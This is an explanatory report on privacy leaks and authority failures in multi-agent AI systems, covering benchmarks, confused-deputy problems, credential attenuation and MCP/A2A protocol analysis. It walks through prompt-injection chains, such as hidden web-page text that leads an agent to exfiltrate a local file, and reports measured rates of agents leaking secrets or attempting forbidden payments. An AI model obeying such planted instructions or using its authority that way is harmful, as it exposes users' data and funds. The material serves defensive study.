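Disclosing information can be wrong even when the information is not secret. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, an employee may tell the personnel department about a spinal condition to get a suitable chair. Passing that fact to an insurer setting the employee's premium would break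 the norms under which the employee shared it.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies this idea to combined disclosures and sets three conditions for a compositional privacy harm:

- Every step is lawful in itself.
- Removing or changing any one step would have prevented the harm.
- The whole chain carries information outside the norms of its original setting, or outside a legal rule that protects it, with a real effect on the person.

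Anyone who reviews a single step will therefore be right to approve it. *Beyond Disclosure* notes that a company that merges its own data sources already faces scrutiny under data-protection law, and that the hard cases are those in which no company ever holds all the information.

How well the theory fits agents is disputed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one camp that wants to discard it because agents operate where norms are not yet settled, and another that would keep the basic idea but change how developers apply it. An agent may carry out one instruction through several services at once, so even its developer may not know in advance which norms apply.

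Consent and confidentiality terms are easy to lose because they are usually recorded separately from the data. The personnel department's agent might order "special model, third floor, Mondays and Tuesdays". The order includes everything the supplier needs for the delivery but omits that the employee agreed to share these details only for that purpose. The supplier's agent could store them and use them months later to answer an unrelated question. Reid and colleagues call it a data obligation failure when data reaches another organisation without the permissions and duties attached to it. The sender cannot take the data back, and if the message is free text, the receiving agent cannot tell which details the sender included by mistake.

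One remedy is a sticky policy, a set of conditions that travels with the data. It works only if the recipient's software enforces the conditions. Even a willing recipient may be unable to honour a later withdrawal of consent. Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes data already written to an agent's memory or search index. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations map in advance which data will cross between them and agree on how they will respond to a leak. This map helps each organisation check its legal duties, but it will not show what an outsider can deduce by combining the data.

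### Separate contexts and placeholders

Reid and colleagues also recommend a separate context for each counterparty, so that an agent dealing with one company reads nothing from its dealings with another. A sales agent negotiating with two buyers then cannot reveal the first buyer's budget to the second. Separate contexts are more dependable than telling the agent to be discreet. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and others in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks despite explicit privacy instructions.

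However, separate contexts do not stop an outsider from combining answers from different agents, and they can make the pattern harder to notice. If two people work together and each asks the same agent for half of a dangerous combination, the two conversations look unrelated and harmless to the agent.

Placeholder tokens keep the real data away from the agent. The agent works with a label such as "customer name", and separate software inserts the real value just before sending, if the recipient is allowed to have it. The agent can't be tricked into revealing a value it has never seen, but it also can't reason about that value. For example, a procurement agent that sees only a placeholder for its budget can't tell whether an offer is affordable unless other software makes the comparison.

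Placeholders also don't prevent someone from combining disclosures if they stay the same everywhere. The customer numbers in Patil and colleagues' scenarios were in effect placeholders for people, and they let the questioner join the tables. Using a different placeholder for each recipient would prevent this, but it would also prevent legitimate matching, such as two banks checking whether they are dealing with the same fraudster. Hiding names would not have helped in the chair example, because no agent revealed a name.

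### Good decisions need more sharing, privacy needs less

In the HiddenBench experiments, group decisions improved most when every agent shared all its private facts, but sharing everything is the worst option for privacy. Someone therefore has to decide which facts matter enough to the joint decision to justify revealing them, and to whom.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tests this conflict with a benchmark of 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each of which has a solution if the agents know each other's private facts. In one negotiation, officials and companies discuss renewable power for an electricity grid. The utilities commissioner's agent knows that a hidden data centre will raise demand by 15%, but a confidentiality agreement forbids it from revealing this. The agent needs a fast deal for at least 600 megawatts and cannot explain why. In a run with GPT-5,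 it told another agent that a "new mega project" was coming.

| Model | Private facts leaked without privacy instructions | Private facts leaked with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The instructions named the facts to protect and the penalties for revealing them, but leakage fell by only 4 to 10 percentage points. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 35.1% as GPT-5's figure with instructions.) Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. The agents rarely reached a deal. GPT-4 agents reached one most often, in 13.5% of negotiations without instructions, and Claude and Llama agents never did.

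Juneja and colleagues found that proposals tended to meet more of the parties' requirements when agents leaked more. But GPT-5 leaked least and generally produced the best proposals, so the trade-off is not fixed. A more capable negotiator can apparently do more with the same disclosures. *PiSAs* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each private fact without considering who is allowed to receive it. Under contextual integrity, sharing a fact with the right party may not be a violation.

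Ending conversations sooner might not prevent many leaks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and found no sign that leakage kept building up in longer exchanges. In MAGPIE, too, three of the five models leaked much of their private information by the second or third round, although GPT-5 and Llama leaked later. The kind of question mattered more, with agents disclosing protected information in 25.9% of turns that sought confirmation, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn.

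For some joint decisions, agents need to share only a conclusion drawn from their private data, not the data itself. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer records. They also suggest using cryptographic proofs that let an agent show it has enough money without revealing its balance.

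But even these narrow answers can add up to a leak. If the procurement agent truthfully answers whether a total price is within its budget, the sales agent can keep asking about the price in the middle of the remaining range, halving the range each time. Seventeen answers are enough to find any ceiling up to €100,000 to the nearest euro. The procurement agent therefore has to limit how many such questions it answers, even if the buyer sometimes loses a deal as a result.

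## When one agent acts with another's authority

An agent that lacks permission for an action can sometimes get a more privileged agent to perform it. Security researchers call the privileged agent a confused deputy, a name that comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and that directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

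The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which one applied to which file.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the same failure for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted accesses, where (x, y) means that x may access y. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when

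(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, because it does administrative work there. The assistant runs the query with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

Read literally, the condition also covers legitimate services. An employee can't open the salary database either, but the assistant's job may include telling employees their own salaries. Likewise, the procurement agent in the chair purchase can't query the supplier's stock database, but the sales agent may tell it that 320 chairs are available. The definition therefore works only if R also records what each party may obtain through an agent, which an ordinary list of who can open the database omits.

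Siu and colleagues assume that the requester is a logged-in user. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also count prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, because whoever wrote the injected text uses the agent's authority. This broader definition suits joint systems better, since requests in them often come from another agent or a document.

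### How a read-only request becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace one such request through a chain of agents:

1. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The task requires only reading.
2. The orchestrator reads the inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment.
3. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a specialist finance agent without mentioning the read-only limit.
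4. The finance agent, which has permission to pay, calls a payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service checks the credential and makes the payment.

The limit disappears in step 3 because it existed only in the user's instructions and nothing forced the orchestrator to pass it on. The payment service cannot detect the omission because it never receives the user's request, the email or the hand-off. It can correctly confirm that the credential belongs to the finance agent and that the finance agent may make payments. Many online services use a standard called OAuth to let software act for a user, but an ordinary OAuth permission such as "send email" does not record the task or the permitted recipients, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

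The problem is harder to fix in agents than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler would have made the same mistake every time, so an engineer could reproduce it and test a repair. A language model may refuse a request in one run and accept it in the next. One operating system controlled all the permissions on Hardy's computer, but control over agents' permissions is spread over the user, the companies that run the agents, the agents themselves and outside services. The request can also arrive as ordinary text in an email or a tool's output rather than as a command. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally do not train models to question whether the person or agent that wrote a prompt has the authority to give it. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

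### What agent frameworks check by default

Software could still have stopped the payment by comparing it with the user's permissions before the tool ran. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether three toolkits for building agents do this by default: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, a control the paper calls a capability gate. None checks by default whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model has filled in. They may confirm that an amount is a number, for instance, but not that the money is going to the right account.

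To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model's output with a fixed instruction to redirect a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, and a second demonstration reproduced the problem in LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe comes from its public code, so Stripe's servers may perform further checks. Developers can add checks to any of the toolkits.

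A companion benchmark measured how often models attempt unauthorised actions. The models read material containing a request for a forbidden action, presented as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and 15 flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The test environment blocked any real effect, so these figures count only attempts, and they come from one author's scenarios. Still, a difference this large matters in a joint system, because a company can choose a careful model for its own agent but not for its partner's.

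Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and does not use a model itself. It allows a call only if the tool is on a list, restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a unique key, which helps prevent the same action from running twice. People must write these lists without using any model's output. Otherwise, text that misled the model into naming the wrong account could also get that account approved.

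ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared test. It also blocked all 29 that another model produced over 40 attempts, even though that model was told why each call was refused. An earlier version accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount, because checking whether that value is above the ceiling always returns false. The final version allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the main control test, but that is too few to show how often it would obstruct normal work.

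### When the reviewer is compromised

In a chain of agents, a privileged agent may act only after another agent has approved the request. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that approval is worthless. In the experiment, a simple supervisor program sent each task to a research agent, then to a validator that approved or rejected it, and finally to an executor that could change a store of email records. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

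One test replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe task. This result was built into the test and does not measure how easily a model can be fooled. With two added checks, the executor carried out none, even though the validator was still compromised. One check required a signed, single-use token for the task, and the other used a separate policy program to determine whether the action was allowed.

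Safin and colleagues then tried each check alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy stopped every attack, while the token stopped none. A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the approval, but not that the action is permitted. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, a case this experiment did not test.

The policy's perfect score shows only that the executor obeyed it, because the main version copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. A second version, a handwritten list of which actions could affect which data, did not use the labels and also blocked every unsafe task. The experiment is good evidence for putting the final check outside the chain of agents, but because the same team wrote the list and the tasks, it is weak evidence that a company could easily write a complete policy.

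In another test, the validator was an honest model, but it received a summary of a document that falsely claimed another party had approved the task. No unsafe action got through, even without the executor's checks, but the false claim made the validator so suspicious that it rejected 49% of the safe tasks. Adding an agent that removed such claims before the review cut this to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, which the executor's checks blocked. The planted claim was conspicuous, so a subtler one might have fooled the validator more often.

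### Authority that has gone stale

An agent's authority can change after the agent checks it but before the agent acts. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, the agent's principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity and access system. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit.

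The supplier's agent had no reason to object. The supplier may already have allocated stock or shipped the goods, so the buyer can't simply cancel. The buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

An expiry date on the credential would not reliably have prevented this, because the principal changed the limit while the credential was still valid. Surapani and colleagues note that a credential can outlast its task or expire before the task is finished. They recommend also basing each decision on the state of the task, how often the agent has used the permission and when it last checked the policy.

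### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Delegated authority can also remain in effect after the agent that delegated it is gone. Suppose a supervisor agent starts several helpers and someone then shuts the supervisor down. Unless the system is designed to stop the helpers too, they may keep using their credentials unsupervised.

Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor shut down its helpers when it stops, that every helper have a time limit, and that the platform cap the number of helpers and the resources they use. The shutdown signal is the quickest of these, but a supervisor that crashes may never send it. A time limit still works after a crash, but a helper with a 24-hour limit could keep running for most of a day.

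*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a credential for helper agents that lapses unless their supervisor regularly proves that it is still running. If the credential lapses 60 seconds after the last proof, a helper whose supervisor has stopped keeps its authority for about a minute. But a network failure of the same length would also interrupt legitimate work.

An agent's access is harder to revoke when several supervisors have delegated authority to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which an agent that loses one delegation keeps its access as long as another valid one remains. This makes sense for a warehouse agent that serves both the purchasing and accounting departments. But a manager who withdraws the purchasing department's delegation may wrongly assume that the agent has lost its access.

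### Repairing the chain of authority

The main fixes come from established computer security. Each action should be traceable to a person who permitted it. The user's permission becomes a signed credential, and every agent that delegates part of it adds a signed record of what it passed on and to whom. In the invoice example, the payment service could then have detected that the finance agent was acting on a read-only request. But a complete record may expose a company's internal arrangements to outsiders, and how much of it a service should receive is still an open question, according to Surapani and colleagues.

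The next repair is attenuation, under which delegated permissions can shrink at each step but never grow. *Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses the rule as an intersection:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, and Rᵢ is the set the receiving agent's role allows. The table applies the rule to the invoice request over three hops.

| Recipient | What its role allows | What remains for this task |
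|---|---|---|
| User's original grant | – | Read invoices, read supplier list, draft emails |
| Orchestrator | Read invoices, read supplier list, draft emails, send emails | Read invoices, read supplier list, draft emails |
| Finance agent | Read invoices, read supplier list, make payments | Read invoices, read supplier list |
| Accounting tool | Read invoices, make payments | Read invoices |

The finance agent and the accounting tool are both allowed to make payments for other tasks, but not for this one, because the intersection of permissions can't include one that the user never gave. Software outside the agents has to calculate this intersection, because the text in the email could mislead the orchestrator's model into including payments.

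Cryptography can prevent an agent from removing a limit later. A macaroon, a type of credential introduced in 2014, uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a piece of text:

c₀ = HMAC(secret key, identifier)

cₙ = HMAC(cₙ₋₁, condition n)

Each agent passes on all the conditions but only the latest code. The next agent can add a condition by using that code as the key to compute a new code. It cannot remove a condition it received, because it would need an earlier code, which it cannot work out from the latest one. The service that holds the secret key recalculates the whole sequence and rejects the credential if the final code doesn't match the one it was given.

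Attenuation requires agreement on which permissions are narrower than others. A limit of €10,000 is narrower than one of €20,000, but it is less obvious whether "prepare an order" is narrower than "negotiate with suppliers". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that which permissions count as narrower remains specific to each field. Companies that disagree about what "authorised" means will therefore have trouble attenuating permissions.

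Narrowing each delegation separately also doesn't limit the total authority delegated. A procurement agent with a €100,000 spending limit could give two helpers limits of €60,000 each. Both are lower than its own, but together the helpers could spend €120,000. Preventing this requires a shared running total. *Bounded Agents* sets session-wide ceilings on, for example, irreversible effects and the number of delegation steps, and uses software outside the agents to track them.

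Credentials should also be short-lived and tied to the agent that received them. If the finance agent's credential expires after five minutes, a thief or an orphaned helper has little time to use it. Tying it to the finance agent's identity makes a stolen copy useless unless the thief can also impersonate that agent.

Finally, an agent's authority needs a fresh check before the agent commits its principal to anything. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the verifier starts with the last agent's credential and works back to the original grant. It checks every signature, whether each delegation stayed within the limits of the one before it, and whether any part of the chain has been revoked. It never relies on an earlier result. For the server purchase, the verifier would also have to look up the current spending limit, because an old credential could still show $20,000.

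The limit can also change between the check and the signature. If the agent checks at 10:00 and signs at 10:05, it will miss a change made at 10:02. It is safer for the system that records the order to check the limit in the same step. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, which would give the principal time to catch a mistake after the agents have agreed.

Checking for revoked credentials helps only after someone has revoked them. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) therefore examines whether a security alert about one agent should restrict the agents it delegated to before anyone revokes their credentials. Restricting them early limits the damage if the alert is right but stops legitimate work if it is wrong.

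### What existing systems provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared existing systems with eight requirements, assuming that an attacker could control everything an agent's model produced. They ran a scripted test in the agent framework LangGraph and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. They judged that none of the three met any of the requirements by default. Mellafe Zuvic's audit had independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

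MCP did better because its authorisation specification provides for short-lived credentials that each work on only one server. But it neither narrows permissions when one agent delegates to another nor records the chain of delegation.

Dantuluri and Sundi also rated nine standards, including MCP's authorisation rules. The table lists those they considered sufficient for each requirement.

| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it |
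|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a human grant | OAuth Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Permissions that can only narrow | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Credentials tied to their holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, OAuth Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that takes effect promptly | None |
| Complete, tamper-evident records | None |
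| Enforcement outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

These ratings are the paper's interpretation of the specifications, and some are debatable. For example, the paper notes elsewhere that none of the standards requires enforcement outside the model. But the gap in revocation matters, because addressing both stale authority and orphaned agents requires a reliable way to withdraw a permission.

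Researchers built a broker, a program that issues narrowed credentials and checks every tool call, to show that developers could combine the existing pieces. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged credentials. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised helper could perform 1.5 actions on average with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited a broad credential. The size of that difference depends on the simulated tasks. With the broker, the number of actions a compromised helper could perform depended on its task rather than on how many tools the company had, and this should also hold in larger systems. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, too little time to justify skipping it.

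These tests used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product based on the same principles. The broker also handled simple pairs of tools and resources, and translating a real request into such a pair may be harder than handling the pair.

*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system that would work alongside MCP and A2A. A registry gives each agent a signed identity card that records its developer, code, operator, deployment setting and the upper limit on its permissions. If an agent creates a helper, the helper receives its own card with no more permissions than its parent and no later expiry date. Revoking the parent's card also invalidates the cards of all its descendants. The design thus combines attenuation with protection against orphaned helpers, but it is only a proposal, and the paper leaves performance tests and experience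 from real deployments to later papers.

InterSAGE would also help less between companies than within one. A helper must belong to the same tenant as its parent, which in practice usually means the same organisation, so this kind of delegation cannot cross company boundaries. Agents from different companies instead open a session in which the permissions can't exceed

S_A ∩ S_B

where S_A and S_B are the most that each agent may do. In the chair purchase, the procurement agent may sign orders but not accept them, and the sales agent may accept orders but not sign them. If the cards described permissions in these terms, the two agents would have none in common and could not trade. Zou and colleagues give broader examples, such as reading files, which both agents might share, but permissions that broad wouldn't limit what the buyer's agent could order. As with the employee who asks for their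 own salary, the rules need to distinguish between permission to do something and permission to ask another agent to do it.

The companies would also have to trust the registry, because anyone who obtained its signing key could issue false cards. A marketplace could require its members to accept one registry, but companies that find each other through a web search may not have one in common.

### Misuse of valid authority

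An agent can misuse its authority without exceeding it. Suppose the procurement agent has a fresh, traceable permission to buy 500 chairs from any approved supplier for up to €100,000. Because of misleading text in one supplier's catalogue, it pays that supplier €99,000, although another approved supplier offers equivalent chairs for €92,500. The purchase passes every check because the supplier is approved, the price is within the limit and the principal wants chairs.

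Narrower permissions leave less room for this. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the wording of the user's request, but they caution that the request may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce a permission that is too broad. Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together, as in the payroll leak or when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an email. Information-flow control can catch this by tracking how private or untrusted data moves between tools, models, memory and outputs.

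For large or irreversible actions, the remaining safeguard is a person's approval, but people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. Surapani and colleagues therefore want such requests to be rare and to show both the action and what influenced the agent's choice. The buyer of the chairs would need to see the competing quotations, because nothing in the €99,000 order looks wrong by itself.

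## What breaks where tools and protocols are connected

If an agent has one tool that fetches web pages and another that reads local files, text on a web page can steer it into sending a private file to a stranger. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) demonstrates this with a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o mini and used two MCP servers. One server, from Anthropic, fetched web pages. The other, from the MCP community, converted pages and files into Markdown, a simple text format. The user asked only for a web page, which Snyk's researchers had prepared:

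1. The fetch server returned the page, including a paragraph that human visitors could not see.
2. The host added the page to the text that the model reads, and the model treated the hidden paragraph as an instruction.
3. The model requested a local file, and the file server returned it.
4. The model asked the fetch server to open a web address with the file's contents written into it, which delivered them to whoever ran that address.

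Each request was valid under MCP, since these servers are meant to fetch pages and read files. MCP also isolates servers from one another, but that didn't help because the two servers never communicated. The model connected them by reading the output of one and then calling the other. As in the payroll leak, the harm required two capabilities that were each harmless alone.

This demonstration did not target a real user. It also relied on a flaw that let the file server read any file on the machine, and the server's maintainers fixed the flaw in May 2025. But a server that can read only one approved folder could still expose a confidential document in that folder.

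### Who could have stopped it

Several components could have interrupted the sequence. The table compares what each could have done with what Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires or recommends for it. A product must follow every "must" in a technical standard to comply, but its developer may ignore a "should" for a good reason.

| Component | What it could have done | What MCP asks of it |
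|---|---|---|
| Fetch server | Remove hidden text, refuse unfamiliar addresses | Must sanitise its output and control access |
| File server | Read only from approved folders | Must validate requests and control access |
| Host | Block file reads and outgoing requests once a web page has entered the conversation | Should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |

A rule that text from the web must not authorise the agent to read a file and send it out would have prevented the leak, but none of these duties amounts to that rule. The fetch server has no information about the agent's ability to read files, and the file server has none about what prompted the request. Only the host has both. MCP's architecture page describes the host as controlling interactions between servers, but as a design principle without a "must".

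MCP's closest safeguard against injected instructions is the requirement that servers sanitise their output, but MCP does not define what sanitising means. A server can remove invisible text, but it cannot reliably detect malicious instructions in visible text. A user who asks for an article about prompt injection may also want the server to keep the examples.

Asking the user for approval is not dependable either. In another of Snyk's demonstrations, the coding assistant Cursor asked for approval, but the request looked like an ordinary cloud command with a short addition at the end. Hosts also differ in how much they check. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compared seven hosts and found that Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while Cursor was highly susceptible to instructions from one tool to misuse another.

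### How AgentThread searches for failures

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Snyk's case to introduce AgentThread, a system that searches protocols for such failures. People first collect each protocol's specification and official software. AgentThread then extracts the sentences that state a duty and records who has it and whether the wording is "must", "should" or "may". Automatic checks reject any record that does not point to a real passage.

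AgentThread translates these records into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them. Some steps belong to an attacker, who can plant instructions in a tool's output, exaggerate what a tool is allowed to do, or pass on more authority than they received. The researchers also write conditions that should hold in every state, such as this one:

session is closed ⇒ its credential is revoked

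A program called TLC checks the possible sequences of up to 12 operations and reports the shortest one that breaks the condition, called a counterexample. In the counterexample for MCP, a session opened and closed while its credential remained valid, without any attacker. If TLC finds no counterexample, the protocol could still fail in a longer sequence or a larger system.

A counterexample shows only that the written rules permit a failure, so AgentThread next tests it on real software. A hand-written adapter turns each step into a call to the protocol's official developer kit, and AgentThread checks whether the kit prevents the violation. When AgentThread cannot run the sequence, the researchers search the source code for a control that would have stopped the violation.

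### What it found in single protocols

Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks each to MCP, A2A and three less widely known protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) emphasises verified identities, the Agent Communication Protocol covers agents' sessions and capabilities, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. Of the 55 results, 35 were failures, 10 were passes and 10 were not applicable. MCP failed all 10 checks that applied to it, and A2A failed 6 of 10.

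They also ran 80 tests on the protocols' software. The paper's main results list 12 of the 35 failures as confirmed, but its summary of the tests is inconsistent with this, as it also lists failures in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol as confirmed. In the most concrete tests, all 11 kinds of planted instruction passed unchanged through three official MCP servers, which fetch web pages, query databases and manage code. This shows that the servers forward such text, but not that a model would obey it.

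The figure of 35 combines failures of different kinds, depending on where the check came from.

| Basis for the check | Example | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A "must" in the specification | MCP servers must sanitise output, but planted instructions pass through | Breach of the standard |
| A "should" in the specification | MCP recommends that credentials expire, but one can outlive its session | Gap in following or enforcing a recommendation |
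| The researchers' own list | A2A does not limit how much authority an agent can pass on | Gap in the design |

Zheng and colleagues label their checks this way and call a failure a protocol violation only if a "must" supports it. The four A2A failures they confirmed in software all come from their own list, as do the failures in the Agent Client Protocol. Counting only breaches of written rules would therefore give a total far below 35.

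The MCP specification has required servers to sanitise output since its first version in 2024. Failure to do so is the clearest breach, though even this is arguable. The developer kit does not sanitise output, but the rule applies to servers, and the kit is only a set of parts for building them. The results from the official servers are better evidence, although without a definition of "sanitise" it is hard to say what a compliant server would do.

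A gap in a protocol's design can be more dangerous than a violation of its rules. Zheng and colleagues consider the worst single-protocol failure to be in the Agent Client Protocol, which does not restrict where a coding agent can write files and makes asking permission optional. Instructions hidden in a code repository could therefore lead the agent to change security settings outside the project without anyone breaking the protocol's rules.

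### From a web page to another agent's authority

A bridge is software that carries content or requests from one protocol or server to another. Suppose the procurement agent in the chair purchase reads a supplier's web page through an MCP server and delegates work to other agents over A2A. It is then a bridge between the two protocols, and this sequence becomes possible:

1. The MCP server returns the page without removing a planted instruction.
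2. The procurement agent treats the instruction as part of its task.
3. Over A2A, it passes another agent more authority than that agent's original grant allowed, such as a higher spending limit.
4. The MCP records show that the agent read a page, and the A2A records show a delegation. Neither shows that one caused the other.

TLC found a counterexample of this form in a model that combined the two protocols. It requires both, because MCP has no delegation and A2A does not include the web page. Zheng and colleagues conclude that fixing each protocol separately will not be enough, which is partly right. Attenuation alone would block step 3 by preventing the receiving agent's authority from growing, but it would not stop the procurement agent from requesting something harmful that the receiving agent was already allowed to do.

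The model also leaves out how language models behave. It allows a planted instruction to take over the bridge but doesn't estimate how often a real language model would obey one. Zheng and colleagues had no production bridge between MCP and A2A to test, so they showed this counterexample only in the model.

Eight combined models produced counterexamples for 30 of 43 security obligations. Software tests covered only two of the combinations, a chain of MCP servers and a connection between MCP and the Agent Client Protocol. A test of the second confirmed that planted text could get through.

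The researchers wrote the 43 obligations themselves, as they did many of the single-protocol checks, and their selection affects the failure rate. Thirty-one obligations describe risks at the boundary between protocols. The other 12 test whether a bridge stays within its own permissions, for example by not inventing a login. Thirteen of the 43 obligations held, so between 18 and 30 of the 31 boundary risks produced a counterexample. None of these figures estimates how often real systems fail.

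### Three patterns of failure

The idea behind the combined models comes from an earlier paper by two members of the same team. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, proposed a principle called composition safety, under which the security properties of each protocol must survive when a bridge connects it to another. They described three ways in which this can fail:

- **Cascade.** A weakness in one protocol causes harm in another, as in the sequence from MCP to A2A.
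- **Chained servers.** One server passes on the output of another that the client may not know about. By trusting the server it can see, the client also trusts the hidden one.
- **Consent bypass.** An operation that needs the user's approval under one protocol runs through another that never asks. Zheng and Zhang call the bridge a confused deputy in this case.

In March 2026 the evidence for all three came from formal models. The model checker TLC found violations of 20 of 21 conditions in five combinations of protocols, and the remaining condition held because of how the model was built. Zheng and Zhang had begun testing software but did not publish confirmation of the combined failures. AgentThread later added four software tests of chained servers, but the cascade from MCP to A2A and the consent bypass were still shown only in models.

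The failure rate depends a lot on which obligations are checked. For the same five combinations, AgentThread again reports 20 failures, but out of 29 obligations, which lowers the rate from 95% to 69%.

In March, Zheng and Zhang expanded ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and rated its specification the least mature of the five. In the June paper, ANP stood for "Agent Network Protocol" and had the strongest built-in security. The two papers' results about ANP are therefore hard to compare.

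One finding from the June models is that ANP's identity checks and encryption don't stop a verified agent from passing on a planted instruction. The encryption protects that instruction along with the rest of the message. The signed approval tokens that Safin and colleagues tested had a similar limit.

### Nobody's job

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each control and whether the official software enforced it. They found 32 gaps, including 18 where the specification assigned the responsibility but the developer kit had no mechanism to carry it out. ANP's identity check was the only security control that was both assigned and enforced. No protocol assigned responsibility for what crosses a bridge.

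Failures caused by combining tools are hard to report as well as to prevent. If a file server reads files it shouldn't, a researcher can tell its maintainer, as Snyk did. But if two servers work as intended and data leaks because they are used together, each maintainer can reasonably reply that their own software has no bug.

In Snyk's case, the host's developer would naturally be responsible, since the host can block a call before it runs. No company is obviously responsible when a bridge connects two companies, because the one running the bridge sees only one side's tools and neither protocol assigns it that responsibility.

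A new connection can also appear after a company has reviewed its system, so the review will not have covered it. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the security company Zenity planted an instruction that made an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw create a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from a bot that the researchers controlled.

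### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A planted instruction can also tell an agent to repeat it. If the agent includes the instruction in a summary or message, the next agent may obey it and pass it on again. Lee and Tiwari named this prompt infection in 2024. Reid and colleagues note that an agent might reword the instruction at each step, which would make it harder to recognise.

Agents can be exposed to the same attack without communicating directly. Two companies that have never dealt with each other may use the same public tool, and anyone who compromises it can reach both. Agents also increasingly build these tools. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute that found the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Attackers may also use A2A agent cards. According to the Agentic AI Foundation,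 the descriptions and example prompts on a card enter the client's model and can carry instructions. A forged card can also copy a trusted agent's details and change only the address.

Whether an instruction spreads widely depends on how many agents read each copy. Suppose an affected agent's output reaches k other agents, and a fraction p of them obey the instruction and pass it on. Each affected agent then affects

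k × p

others on average. The instruction spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it stays below.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions found on real web pages. The instructions worked in 0.2% to 1.1% of cases on larger models that read the page's HTML code, and in up to 8% on small models that read plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes signs that a passage was hidden, so a tool that simplifies pages for an agent can make the agent easier to deceive.

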